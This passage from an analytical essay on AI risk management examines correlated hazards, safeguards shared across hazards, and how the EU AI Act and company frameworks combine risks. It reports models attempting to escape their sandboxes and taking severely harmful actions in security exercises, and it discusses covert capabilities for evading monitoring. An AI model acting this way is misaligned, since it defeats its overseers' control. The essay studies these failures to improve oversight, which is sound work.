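Mythos 5 did badly in both, but the other models didn't follow that pattern. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, yet took a severely harmful action in a third of the security exercises. The correlation is about 0.2 between the two columns and zero between the models' rankings. Eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong link, and Anthropic has reservations about how precisely these simulations rank the models. But the results are hard to reconcile with a single disposition that controls everything.

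A model can also be better at some tasks, and worse at others, than its general capability predicts. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. In a 2025 analysis of much the same data, which Ho and colleagues cite, Greg Burnham found that two components explained most of the variance. One was general capability, and the other combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because that profile was common among Claude models. A company that concentrates on coding could therefore reach its limit for cyberattacks well before its limit for biological weapons.

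Some mitigations also act on one hazard at a time. For example, a company can leave texts about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. Suppose this makes the biology test in the earlier example harder for the model by 0.5 units. The updated model would score 20% instead of 65%, well below the limit, but the manipulation and cyberattack entries would still exceed their limits. A large enough rise in general capability could eventually push the biology score over its limit too, especially if the model could look up the missing information.

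Harm also depends on things outside the model. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory skills, whereas someone planning a cyberattack may need little more than an internet connection. The two hazards can therefore carry very different risks even if a model reaches the same score on tests for both in the same month.

### How much dependence to assume

Capability is the shared cause with the strongest evidence. A company should assume that a generally more capable model will bring every hazard closer to its limit, unless it has a specific reason to expect otherwise, such as data filtering that it has tested. It should also retest for all the hazards after each major update, including those the update wasn't meant to affect.

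The evidence supports a partial link between dispositions, which varies with the model and its training. Training on one kind of misbehaviour has repeatedly changed others, so it would be a mistake to treat the entries as independent. But a company could neglect the tests that reveal the differences if it wrongly assumed that a model which misbehaves in one way will misbehave in every way.

These studies measure how test scores vary across models, or how one model changes after training. They don't measure how often real failures coincide, so none of them provides a number like the beta factor. For example, the correlation of 0.107 between alignment tests can't be used as the probability that a model which evades its monitors will also help with a cyberattack.

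A company can use a failure involving one hazard as evidence about the others, as nuclear analysts do when a pump stops for an unknown reason. After the break-ins, Anthropic tested for the same dispositions in software tasks unrelated to security. Mythos 5 also tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of those runs, which Anthropic might not have learned if it had treated the incidents purely as a cybersecurity problem.

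## One safeguard credited against many AI hazards

An AI company that knows which causes its hazards share must still decide how much its safeguards reduce each hazard. Chemical companies answer the same question with layer-of-protection analysis, in which each safeguard reduces a scenario's estimated frequency. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), specialists at a 1997 conference agreed that the method needed a book, which came out in 2001.

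Under this method, a safeguard earns a reduction, called *credit*, only if it is an *independent protection layer*. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, says such a layer must at least be effective, independent and auditable. The key criterion is independence, which means the safeguard must work regardless of what started the accident or whether other layers have failed.

### Two alarms and one sensor

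Suppose a control system turns off the pump filling a fuel tank when a level sensor shows that the tank is full. If the sensor sticks, the pump keeps running. An alarm that reads the same sensor would not sound, so it gets no credit as a safeguard, but a separate float switch that cuts the pump's power can get full credit.

Now suppose the accident starts because an operator leaves the pump in manual mode. The sensor still works, so the alarm may count this time. As Primatech notes, a safeguard can qualify in one scenario and not in another. The analyst also has to consider who answers the alarm, since it may be the operator who made the mistake. HSE (2016) warns that it is hard to show that operators and their tasks are independent, and that the method doesn't suit complex systems well.

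Many safeguards are only partly independent. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis*, which uses a gas pipeline as its example, argues that giving such safeguards full credit may be too optimistic and giving them no credit too pessimistic. If two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, and half of those failures come from a part they share, the beta-factor model puts the chance that both fail at about 1 in 200. Full credit for both would put it at 1 in 10,000, and credit for only one would put it at 1 in 100.

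The independence test applies to one scenario at a time, so an analyst can credit the float switch in full against both the stuck sensor and the careless operator. This gives the right average if someone adds up the scenarios. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) examines the choice between analysing one starting event and several. Even a correct sum doesn't show that, if the switch seizes, both scenarios lose their protection at once.

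### Which AI hazards rely on the same safeguards

AI companies use a few safeguards against most of their hazards. *Refusal training* teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *Classifiers* are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and can block them. Monitoring means reviewing logs of what models have done. Access controls, including the sandboxes in which agents run, limit who can use a model and what it can reach. A model's *weights* are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it.

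The table shows which hazards depend on each safeguard. It draws on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and the company's other recent documents, and some entries are inferences from how a safeguard works.

| Safeguard | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks by users | Misaligned actions inside the company | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | yes | yes | no independent credit | no independent credit |
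| Classifiers | yes | yes | yes | more testing planned |
| Monitoring | yes | yes | yes | expansion planned |
| Access controls | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Protection of weights | yes | yes | yes | improvement planned |

The last column covers the risk that AI speeds up its own development beyond what people can manage. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, lists the measures Anthropic plans for this risk, including much stronger security, comprehensive logs of AI development, and better testing of the safeguards on released models. These are mostly stronger versions of measures the company already uses elsewhere.

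Refusal training fails the independence test for misaligned actions because it relies on the model's own disposition, which is where the accident starts. An alarm fails the same test if it reads the stuck sensor that caused the accident. A monitor built on another model from the same developer is harder to judge, and probably deserves partial credit.

Protecting the weights matters in every column, and other safeguards depend on it. Classifiers and monitoring run on the company's computers, so someone who stole the weights could use the model without either safeguard.

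A safeguard may also be present in one setting and absent in another. During the break-ins described in the previous section, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, as is standard in security tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards internally. A company therefore can't credit the classifiers on its public service against a hazard that arises in its own laboratory. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of AI agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

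### Six hazards return at once

Suppose an AI company has six hazards, each of which would cause an accident 0.1 times a year without safeguards. (All the figures in this example are invented.) One safeguard covers all six and stops 95% of the accidents, so the expected total is

6 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.03 a year

No safeguard is perfect, and the 95% already allows for some misses. But the company may also be wrong about whether the safeguard works at all. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, the expected total becomes

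0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.087

This is almost three times the first figure. If the safeguard doesn't work, all six hazards return to full strength at once, at 0.6 accidents a year. The table compares this with other arrangements. In the last two rows, a second safeguard stops 80% of whatever gets past the first, and also has a 10% chance of not working.

| Arrangement | Expected accidents a year | Chance that all six hazards are at full strength |
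|---|---|---|
| One shared safeguard that certainly works | 0.03 | none |
| One shared safeguard, 10% chance of not working | 0.087 | 1 in 10 |
| Six separate safeguards, each with a 10% chance of not working | 0.087 | 1 in a million |
| Two shared safeguards that fail independently | 0.024 | 1 in 100 |
| Two shared safeguards that one fault disables | 0.065 | 1 in 10 |

Sharing one safeguard across all six hazards doesn't change the average, but it makes it far more likely that they all lose their protection in the same year. The average rises when two safeguards against the same hazard share a weakness, as the backups do in the beta-factor model. In the last row, the expected total is nearly three times what it would be if the two safeguards failed independently.

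The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a fault of this kind. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers didn't run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback, to which about 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, which might have revealed the fault.

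Anthropic later searched the transcripts, found no clearly concerning misuse, and judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world risk. But it raised its rating for the risk in February from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

### When the main safeguard is that the model can't do it

A company can also credit a model's limitations. If a model can't carry out a harmful plan, the risk is low even if every safeguard is weak.

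METR, which evaluates AI models, relied mainly on this argument when it reviewed Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

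The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Anthropic rates the risk as low. The Next Web reports that it raised the rating from very low after models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests, but Anthropic thinks its arguments "likely still support" the earlier rating and says the change reflects uncertainty. Its case relies heavily on its models' limits. The first of its eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight unnoticed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one did.

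The claim that the model cannot hide what it is doing supports several parts of the argument at once. Anthropic breaks misalignment risk down into the probability that a model is misaligned, the harm that would follow, and the fraction of that harm that its safeguards would miss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the probability is 1 in 100 and the safeguards would miss 10% of the harm. The chance of unmitigated harm is then 1 in 1,000. If the model could hide what it was doing, good results in alignment tests would be less reassuring, so the probability might be 5 in 100. Monitoring would also catch less, so the safeguards might miss 80% of the harm, making the chance 40 in 1,000. Even a 10% chance that the claim is wrong would raise the overall figure from 1 in 1,000 to about 5 in 1,000.

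Anthropic applies the argument to eight *pathways*, or ways that a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. They range from undermining safety research to influencing government decisions. A register could list them as eight separate low risks, even though all eight ratings depend on the same claim. METR (2026) described a similar structure in its review of an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6, where some mitigating factors were specific to each pathway and four general claims applied to all of them.

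Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests for risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. The company reached the same overall conclusion for all three, that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than its best existing model. This is a sensible way to assess a less capable model, but for all three risks it works only if the assessment of the best model is right.

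Limited capability is a good reason to think today's risk is low, and in some ways a better one than a safeguard, because nobody can switch it off by mistake. But a more capable successor can invalidate at once every entry that relies on limited capability. This may already be happening with automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold at the point where automation doubles the pace of AI progress, and believes it hasn't been reached.

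Safeguards have to improve before the models' limits stop providing protection. Anthropic accepted this when it assessed an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It rated the overall risk very low but higher than before, and said it would need to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low.

### Keeping account of shared protection

A company can make a table of hazards and safeguards like the one above, and write in each cell how much credit it claims for the safeguard and in which settings the safeguard operates. It can then remove one safeguard at a time and recalculate the total, as a nuclear plant does when a pump is out of service. In the six-hazard example, removing one safeguard would raise the total from 0.03 to 0.6 accidents a year. Limited capability should have its own row, with a note that the credit lapses when the company trains a more capable model.

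The loss of a widely used safeguard also deserves its own entry in the risk register. The entry would name someone responsible, list what could disable the safeguard, and set out how the company would notice the loss and what it would do until the safeguard was restored, such as suspending access. If a fault disables the safeguard in one year out of ten and lasts the whole year, the expected total is 0.087. If a weekly test reveals the fault and the company repairs it at once, the six hazards are at full strength for at most a week, and the expected total falls to about 0.031. A harmless test request that the classifiers ought to block could reveal a wrong setting within days. Such a test would help much less if the safeguard were running normally but nobody had anticipated the kind of harm that occurred.

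The third remedy is to require stronger evidence for the safeguards that get the most credit. A 10% chance that the safeguard doesn't work adds about 0.01 accidents a year if it is credited against one hazard, and about 0.06 if it is credited against six. To keep the added risk the same, the company would have to reduce its doubt that the safeguard works from 10% to under 2%, which takes far more testing. A reviewer who checks the six entries separately may accept the weaker evidence for each one.

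Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has met that higher standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. External review can still help. A trust with a role in Anthropic's governance can request an external review of each risk report, but it had not requested one for the August report when the report came out.

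### Why one good safeguard may be better than six

Engineers could reasonably object that a company should put its effort into one excellent safeguard instead of six mediocre ones. A shared safeguard gets a larger team and more testing, and it handles more traffic, so its faults may show up sooner. Having six separate safeguards also gives the company more chances to misconfigure one. If each independently has a 10% chance of failing, there is a 47% chance that at least one fails.

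The arithmetic supports the objection. If pooling the effort cuts the chance that the shared safeguard doesn't work from 10% to 2%, the expected total falls from 0.087 to about 0.041 accidents a year, less than half the total with six separate safeguards. The six probably wouldn't be fully independent either, if the same company built them and ran them on the same computers.

But there would still be a 2% chance of all six hazards returning together, and the company might not be able to respond to several accidents at once. For irreversible harms, it should add a second safeguard of a different kind. Ziosi and colleagues group mitigations by whether they act on the training data, the model, the system around it or the wider world, and safeguards from different groups are less likely to fail from the same fault. Against biological weapons, for example, the company could add the data filtering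 described in the previous section. If a wrong setting turned off the classifiers, the model would still lack the knowledge that had been filtered out.

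## How AI laws and company frameworks judge overall risk

Once an AI company has decided how much its safeguards reduce each risk in its register, it has a residual risk for each entry. EU rules also require a judgement about the overall risk, under Article 9(5) of the AI Act for AI systems with sensitive uses and under a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Neither includes a method for combining the separate risks into a total.

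### The legal requirements and their dates

Under Article 9(5), the provider of a "high-risk" AI system must reduce the system's risks until both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams and assisting in robotic surgery. A provider whose system has eighty hazards, each acceptable on its own, would still have to show that the overall risk is acceptable, which the American military standard doesn't require.

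Providers don't have to comply with the EU AI Act's high-risk rules yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in one annex of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

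One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers are meant to follow. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and only give the EU more time. The standards bodies could still use some of that time to develop a method for judging overall risk under Article 9(5).

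The rules for general-purpose models took effect earlier, in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The strictest rules apply to models with *systemic risk*, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply, but only official standards can give them a legal presumption of conformity. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

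### Tiers for each risk, but no method for the whole

The Code's chapter on systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure.

Measure 4.1 covers how a company decides whether to accept these risks. For each of the four, the company defines measurable *tiers*, based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It then has to describe how it will use the tiers to determine whether each risk "and the overall systemic risk are acceptable", and justify its approach. But the measure has no tier, scale or limit for the overall risk, so a company could declare it acceptable whenever each individual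 risk is. Clemens warned against this inference, although the company would at least have to defend it in writing.

The Code's rules on estimates don't help much either. Under Measure 3.4, a company may express a risk as a label such as "moderate", a matrix of verbal ratings, or a matrix of percentages and damage in euros. An analyst can add risks together only if they are expressed in the last form.

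Companies must include a safety margin when they apply their criteria. The margin has to allow for the model improving after testing, tests missing some of what the model can do, and people getting around safeguards. The Code doesn't require companies to widen the margin when there are more risks, but a company with five risks could keep each below a fifth of the total it would accept, so that their sum stays within that total.

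Measure 4.2 allows a company to proceed only if "the systemic risks stemming from the model" are acceptable, and Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify that conclusion in a report to the EU's AI Office. Neither mentions the overall risk again, though it presumably still counts because Measure 4.2 refers back to Measure 4.1. But a company could justify each risk separately in a long report, and a reader might not notice that the overall judgement was missing.

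The Code requires a company to consider the versions of a model together, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards and those in wide use. The company therefore can't treat its public chatbot and an unprotected internal copy as two separate small risks. But the Code doesn't require anyone to add up the risks from different models or different companies. The chapter was drafted on the assumption that the rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies. If 15 companies each had a 1% overall risk of causing a catastrophe each year (an invented figure), they would together cause an average of 0.15 catastrophes a year, or about one every seven years.

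### Thresholds in the companies' own frameworks

In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues published a review of the safety frameworks AI companies had in 2025. They found that the frameworks tend to focus on whether each individual risk is acceptable, and that methods and criteria for combining risks "are often absent or left implicit".

Most companies relied on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger a response. Anthropic and OpenAI required stronger safeguards and security as a model reached higher thresholds. At Meta, crossing a threshold led to outcomes such as not releasing the model. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks also called for safety cases, but only for particular risks. Anthropic's more recent risk report likewise rates risks such as misalignment and automated research separately.

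Capability thresholds are practical because a company can test which ones a model has reached before releasing it. But they are hard to combine, because scores on a biology test and a hacking test have no common unit and their sum doesn't measure anything. In a 2024 paper that Ziosi and colleagues cite, Koessler and colleagues pointed out that such tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. Two models with the same score can pose very different risks if one has a hundred times as many users or weaker safeguards.

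Setting thresholds separately for each domain also leaves no rule for a model that reaches several at once. If one update puts three domains over their limits, as in the earlier example of four safety margins, the separate thresholds don't require anyone to judge whether the combination is acceptable. A company could fix this without calculating any probabilities by requiring senior managers to review the whole model whenever it reaches new thresholds in two or more domains.

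Ziosi and colleagues also found that the frameworks often lacked the safety margins the Code requires. Total risk matters most when several risks are just below their thresholds, and a company without margins may be in that position.

### Five risks of 0.8%

A company that wants to combine its risks needs a common measure, such as the yearly chance of a catastrophe. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) suggest breaking each estimate into steps. For example, there might be a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a 20% chance that someone misuses it during the year if it does, and an 8% chance that the misuse succeeds. Multiplying these gives 0.8%. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

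Suppose a company limits the chance of catastrophe in any single domain to 1% a year, and each of its five domains has a 0.8% chance. Every domain meets the limit, but the expected number of catastrophes across all five is 0.04 a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 3.9% in a year and 33% in ten years. Shared causes could lower those chances, but they would not lower the expected number.

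The table compares three ways to judge this company and two others. It assumes that a catastrophe in any domain would be equally bad.

| Yearly risk in five domains | Worst entry, limit 1% | Average, limit 1% | Sum, limit 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% in all five | 0.8%, passes | 0.8%, passes | 4%, fails |
| 3% in one, 0.1% in the others | 3%, fails | 0.68%, passes | 3.4%, fails |
| 1.2% in one, 0.1% in the others | 1.2%, fails | 0.32%, passes | 1.6%, passes |

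Wisakanto and colleagues judge overall risk by the worst entry. Their method, adapted from industries such as nuclear power, gives each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. A lookup table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The final report card shows the highest level in each part of the assessment and the highest overall, so that averaging can't dilute a serious risk. For example, the second company in the table has a 3% risk in one domain, but its average looks fine.

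The worst entry doesn't reveal the first company's problem, but the error has a limit. For *n* risks of the same kind,

worst entry ≤ sum ≤ *n* × worst entry

With five domains, the total risk can be at most five times the worst entry. That gap is less than one level on the likelihood scale, where most levels differ by roughly a factor of ten. With two hundred scenarios, the gap could exceed two levels. Wisakanto and colleagues partly compensate by also reporting how many scenarios fall into each combination of severity and likelihood, so a careful reader could notice many scenarios just below the worst one.

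Another common method is a *weighted sum*, in which the assessor multiplies each risk by a weight and adds the results. If the weights are the losses from each accident, the sum is the expected loss from the whole hazard log. But if the weights add up to one, the result is an average, and anyone can lower it by adding harmless entries. The second company could cut its average from 0.68% to 0.34% by listing five more domains with no risk. Splitting a hazard into smaller ones has the same effect, so an average is probably the worst of the three measures for controlling total risk.

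### Trading one risk for another

Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle called *globally at least equivalent*, under which an organisation may accept a risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. For example, the first company in the table might release an update that raises its cyber risk from 0.8% to 0.95%, together with better classifiers that cut its biological risk from 0.8% to 0.5%. Its total risk would fall from 4% to 3.85%.

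Article 9(5) and Measure 4.1 allow trades like this only while each risk stays acceptable by itself. If the cyber risk rose to 1.2%, no improvement elsewhere could make up for it. Ziosi and colleagues consider it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the overall risk unacceptable. Under the Code, this makes little practical difference because a company can't proceed in either case.

A company can abuse a trade by counting an improvement it would have made anyway. If it had already planned the better classifiers, the public would have faced a total risk of 3.7% without the trade. The cyber update cancels half of that improvement, yet the company can still truthfully report that its total risk has fallen.

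### An explicit budget

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a more explicit limit on the whole. They define an AI system's risk *R* as its expected harm over a given period and divide it into three parts:

R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

Each of the three parts has its own budget, and these add up to the total budget. A separate program monitors the AI system's inputs and actions and predicts what will happen next. When a prediction is wrong, the program estimates which part has probably become riskier. It can then intervene, for instance by restricting the system's hardware. The aim is to keep the chance that any part exceeds its budget during a set period below a chosen level.

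Limiting each part is stricter than limiting only the sum. If three parts each have a budget of 1 unit and their risks are 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the total of 2.2 is within the overall budget of 3. The program would still intervene because the first part is over its own budget. A shared budget would be more flexible, but someone would have to approve each transfer.

Banerjee and Raju divide risk by its source in the system rather than by hazard, so a company couldn't use their budget to work out how much risk it may accept from cyberattacks and how much from loss of control. They treat the sum of the risks from each source as a working approximation, because data, hardware and model interact.

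Their mathematical guarantees depend on the program accurately estimating how likely a part is to exceed its budget. It can plausibly do this for harms that happen often enough to learn from, such as wrong medical advice, but much less plausibly for a catastrophe that has never happened, particularly if the system behaves normally until shortly beforehand. A budget for such risks could still guide decisions before release, but monitoring ordinary behaviour would give little warning that the system had exceeded it.

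### Comparing a model with an earlier one

The Code lets a company do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. If the new model meets this standard for a particular risk, the company doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk. It also may not have to publish a summary of its report.

The comparison starts with a *safe reference model*. This is either a model that was on the market before the Code came out, or one that has completed the full assessment with acceptable results. The company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model then has to meet three conditions:

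- The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on short tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to that harm, though the company may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

If a company compared each model with the one before, the risk could drift upwards, as it can with a series of very small changes at a nuclear plant.

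The Code doesn't make clear whether it permits such a chain. A model released since the Code came out can become a reference only after the full assessment, but a "similarly safe" model may skip parts of that assessment. If a model that skipped them can still become a reference, small increases in risk can build on each other. Disqualifying it would prevent this, because every comparison would then be with a fully assessed model or one from before the Code. The AI Office could settle the matter by stating that a model which relied on the exemption can't serve as a reference.

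The tiers would still set a fixed limit on a chain of comparisons, because a model that reached a new tier would need a new judgement. But the companies define those tiers themselves, and a wide tier leaves much room for drift.

Companies also make the comparison one risk at a time. A model could add 0.04 percentage points to each of five risks. Its developer might reasonably call each increase immaterial, but together they would add 0.2 points to the total. The Code has no separate test of whether the overall risk is similar.

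Drift through this exemption is probably slow. New flagship models usually improve by far more than a "minor" amount, so the exemption is mainly useful for smaller or cheaper models. Comparisons with other companies' models may matter more. For example, the Code's security rules don't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download. This is sensible for a single model, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But when one company releases a powerful model for download, every developer with a weaker one may drop those protections.

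Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar problem with *marginal risk*, the extra risk that a model adds over a baseline. Companies choose different baselines, such as their own previous model, a competitor's model or human performance. If the baselines keep rising, the industry's total risk can grow even though every company correctly reports that its latest model adds very little.

### The case against a total

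Wisakanto and colleagues object to reducing a system's assessment to a single figure because this loses critical information about how risks differ and interact. They prefer to group scenarios by the part of society affected, such as public health, critical infrastructure or the economy. Ziosi and colleagues add that some harms may not be comparable. A company can count deaths and estimate financial losses, but it has no obvious way to combine either with discrimination or a loss of trust in institutions.

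This is a good argument against combining every kind of harm into one total, but a company can still add up harms of the same kind. For example, it can add deaths from a biological attack, from a cyberattack on a hospital and from an AI system that escapes control. It could set one limit for deaths and another for economic damage, just as the automated vehicle has separate budgets for deaths and serious injuries. Discrimination and loss of trust would still need a separate judgement.

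Weak evidence is a more serious problem. Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control. Estimates for cyberattacks have a better basis. Ziosi and colleagues describe one method in which researchers divide a typical attack into steps, estimate how the attack would go without AI, and use test scores to judge how much AI helps at each step. Researchers have applied this method to nine kinds of cyber risk. But if a reasonably well-supported cyber estimate is added to a guess about loss of control, the total is little more reliable than the guess.

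A company could rely less on such estimates by using them only to set the thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues cite Koessler and colleagues among those who offer guidance on basing capability thresholds on levels of risk and specific scenarios. A company could extend this approach to total risk. With a limit of 2% a year and five domains, it might allow 0.3% for each and keep 0.5% in reserve for risks it hasn't thought of. It would then estimate the level of capability at which a model with the planned safeguards would use up each domain's share. After that, everyday decisions would depend on test results.

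Aviation regulators did much the same when they divided a target for the whole aircraft into a limit for each failure condition. They could later check the result against millions of flights, but AI companies can't check their estimates for catastrophes this way. A company would therefore have to revisit its thresholds often, and a poor estimate could leave all of them too high. But the company would at least have written down its estimates, so a reviewer could challenge them.

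Critics also worry about false precision. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can conceal uncertainty, and Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands partly for this reason. The bands still allow a rough total, as they do in a hazard log. If the company's limit falls within the range of that total, it can't yet justify concluding under Measure 4.1 that the overall risk is acceptable, so it should narrow the range or add safeguards. Calling the overall risk "moderate" would avoid false precision but hide that the company doesn't know whether the risk is within its limit.

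A safety case, by contrast, starts with the overall risk. In the version that Clymer and colleagues proposed, the developer makes one claim, that the system won't cause a catastrophe, and lists the specific outcomes under it. The developer therefore has to explain why the list is complete and why the outcomes are still unlikely enough when taken together.

The last part is very hard to prove. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies, and that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. A sum of listed risks and a set of separate thresholds have the same weakness, but a safety case at least requires the developer to defend the claim that the list is complete, which gives an outside reviewer a specific claim to challenge.
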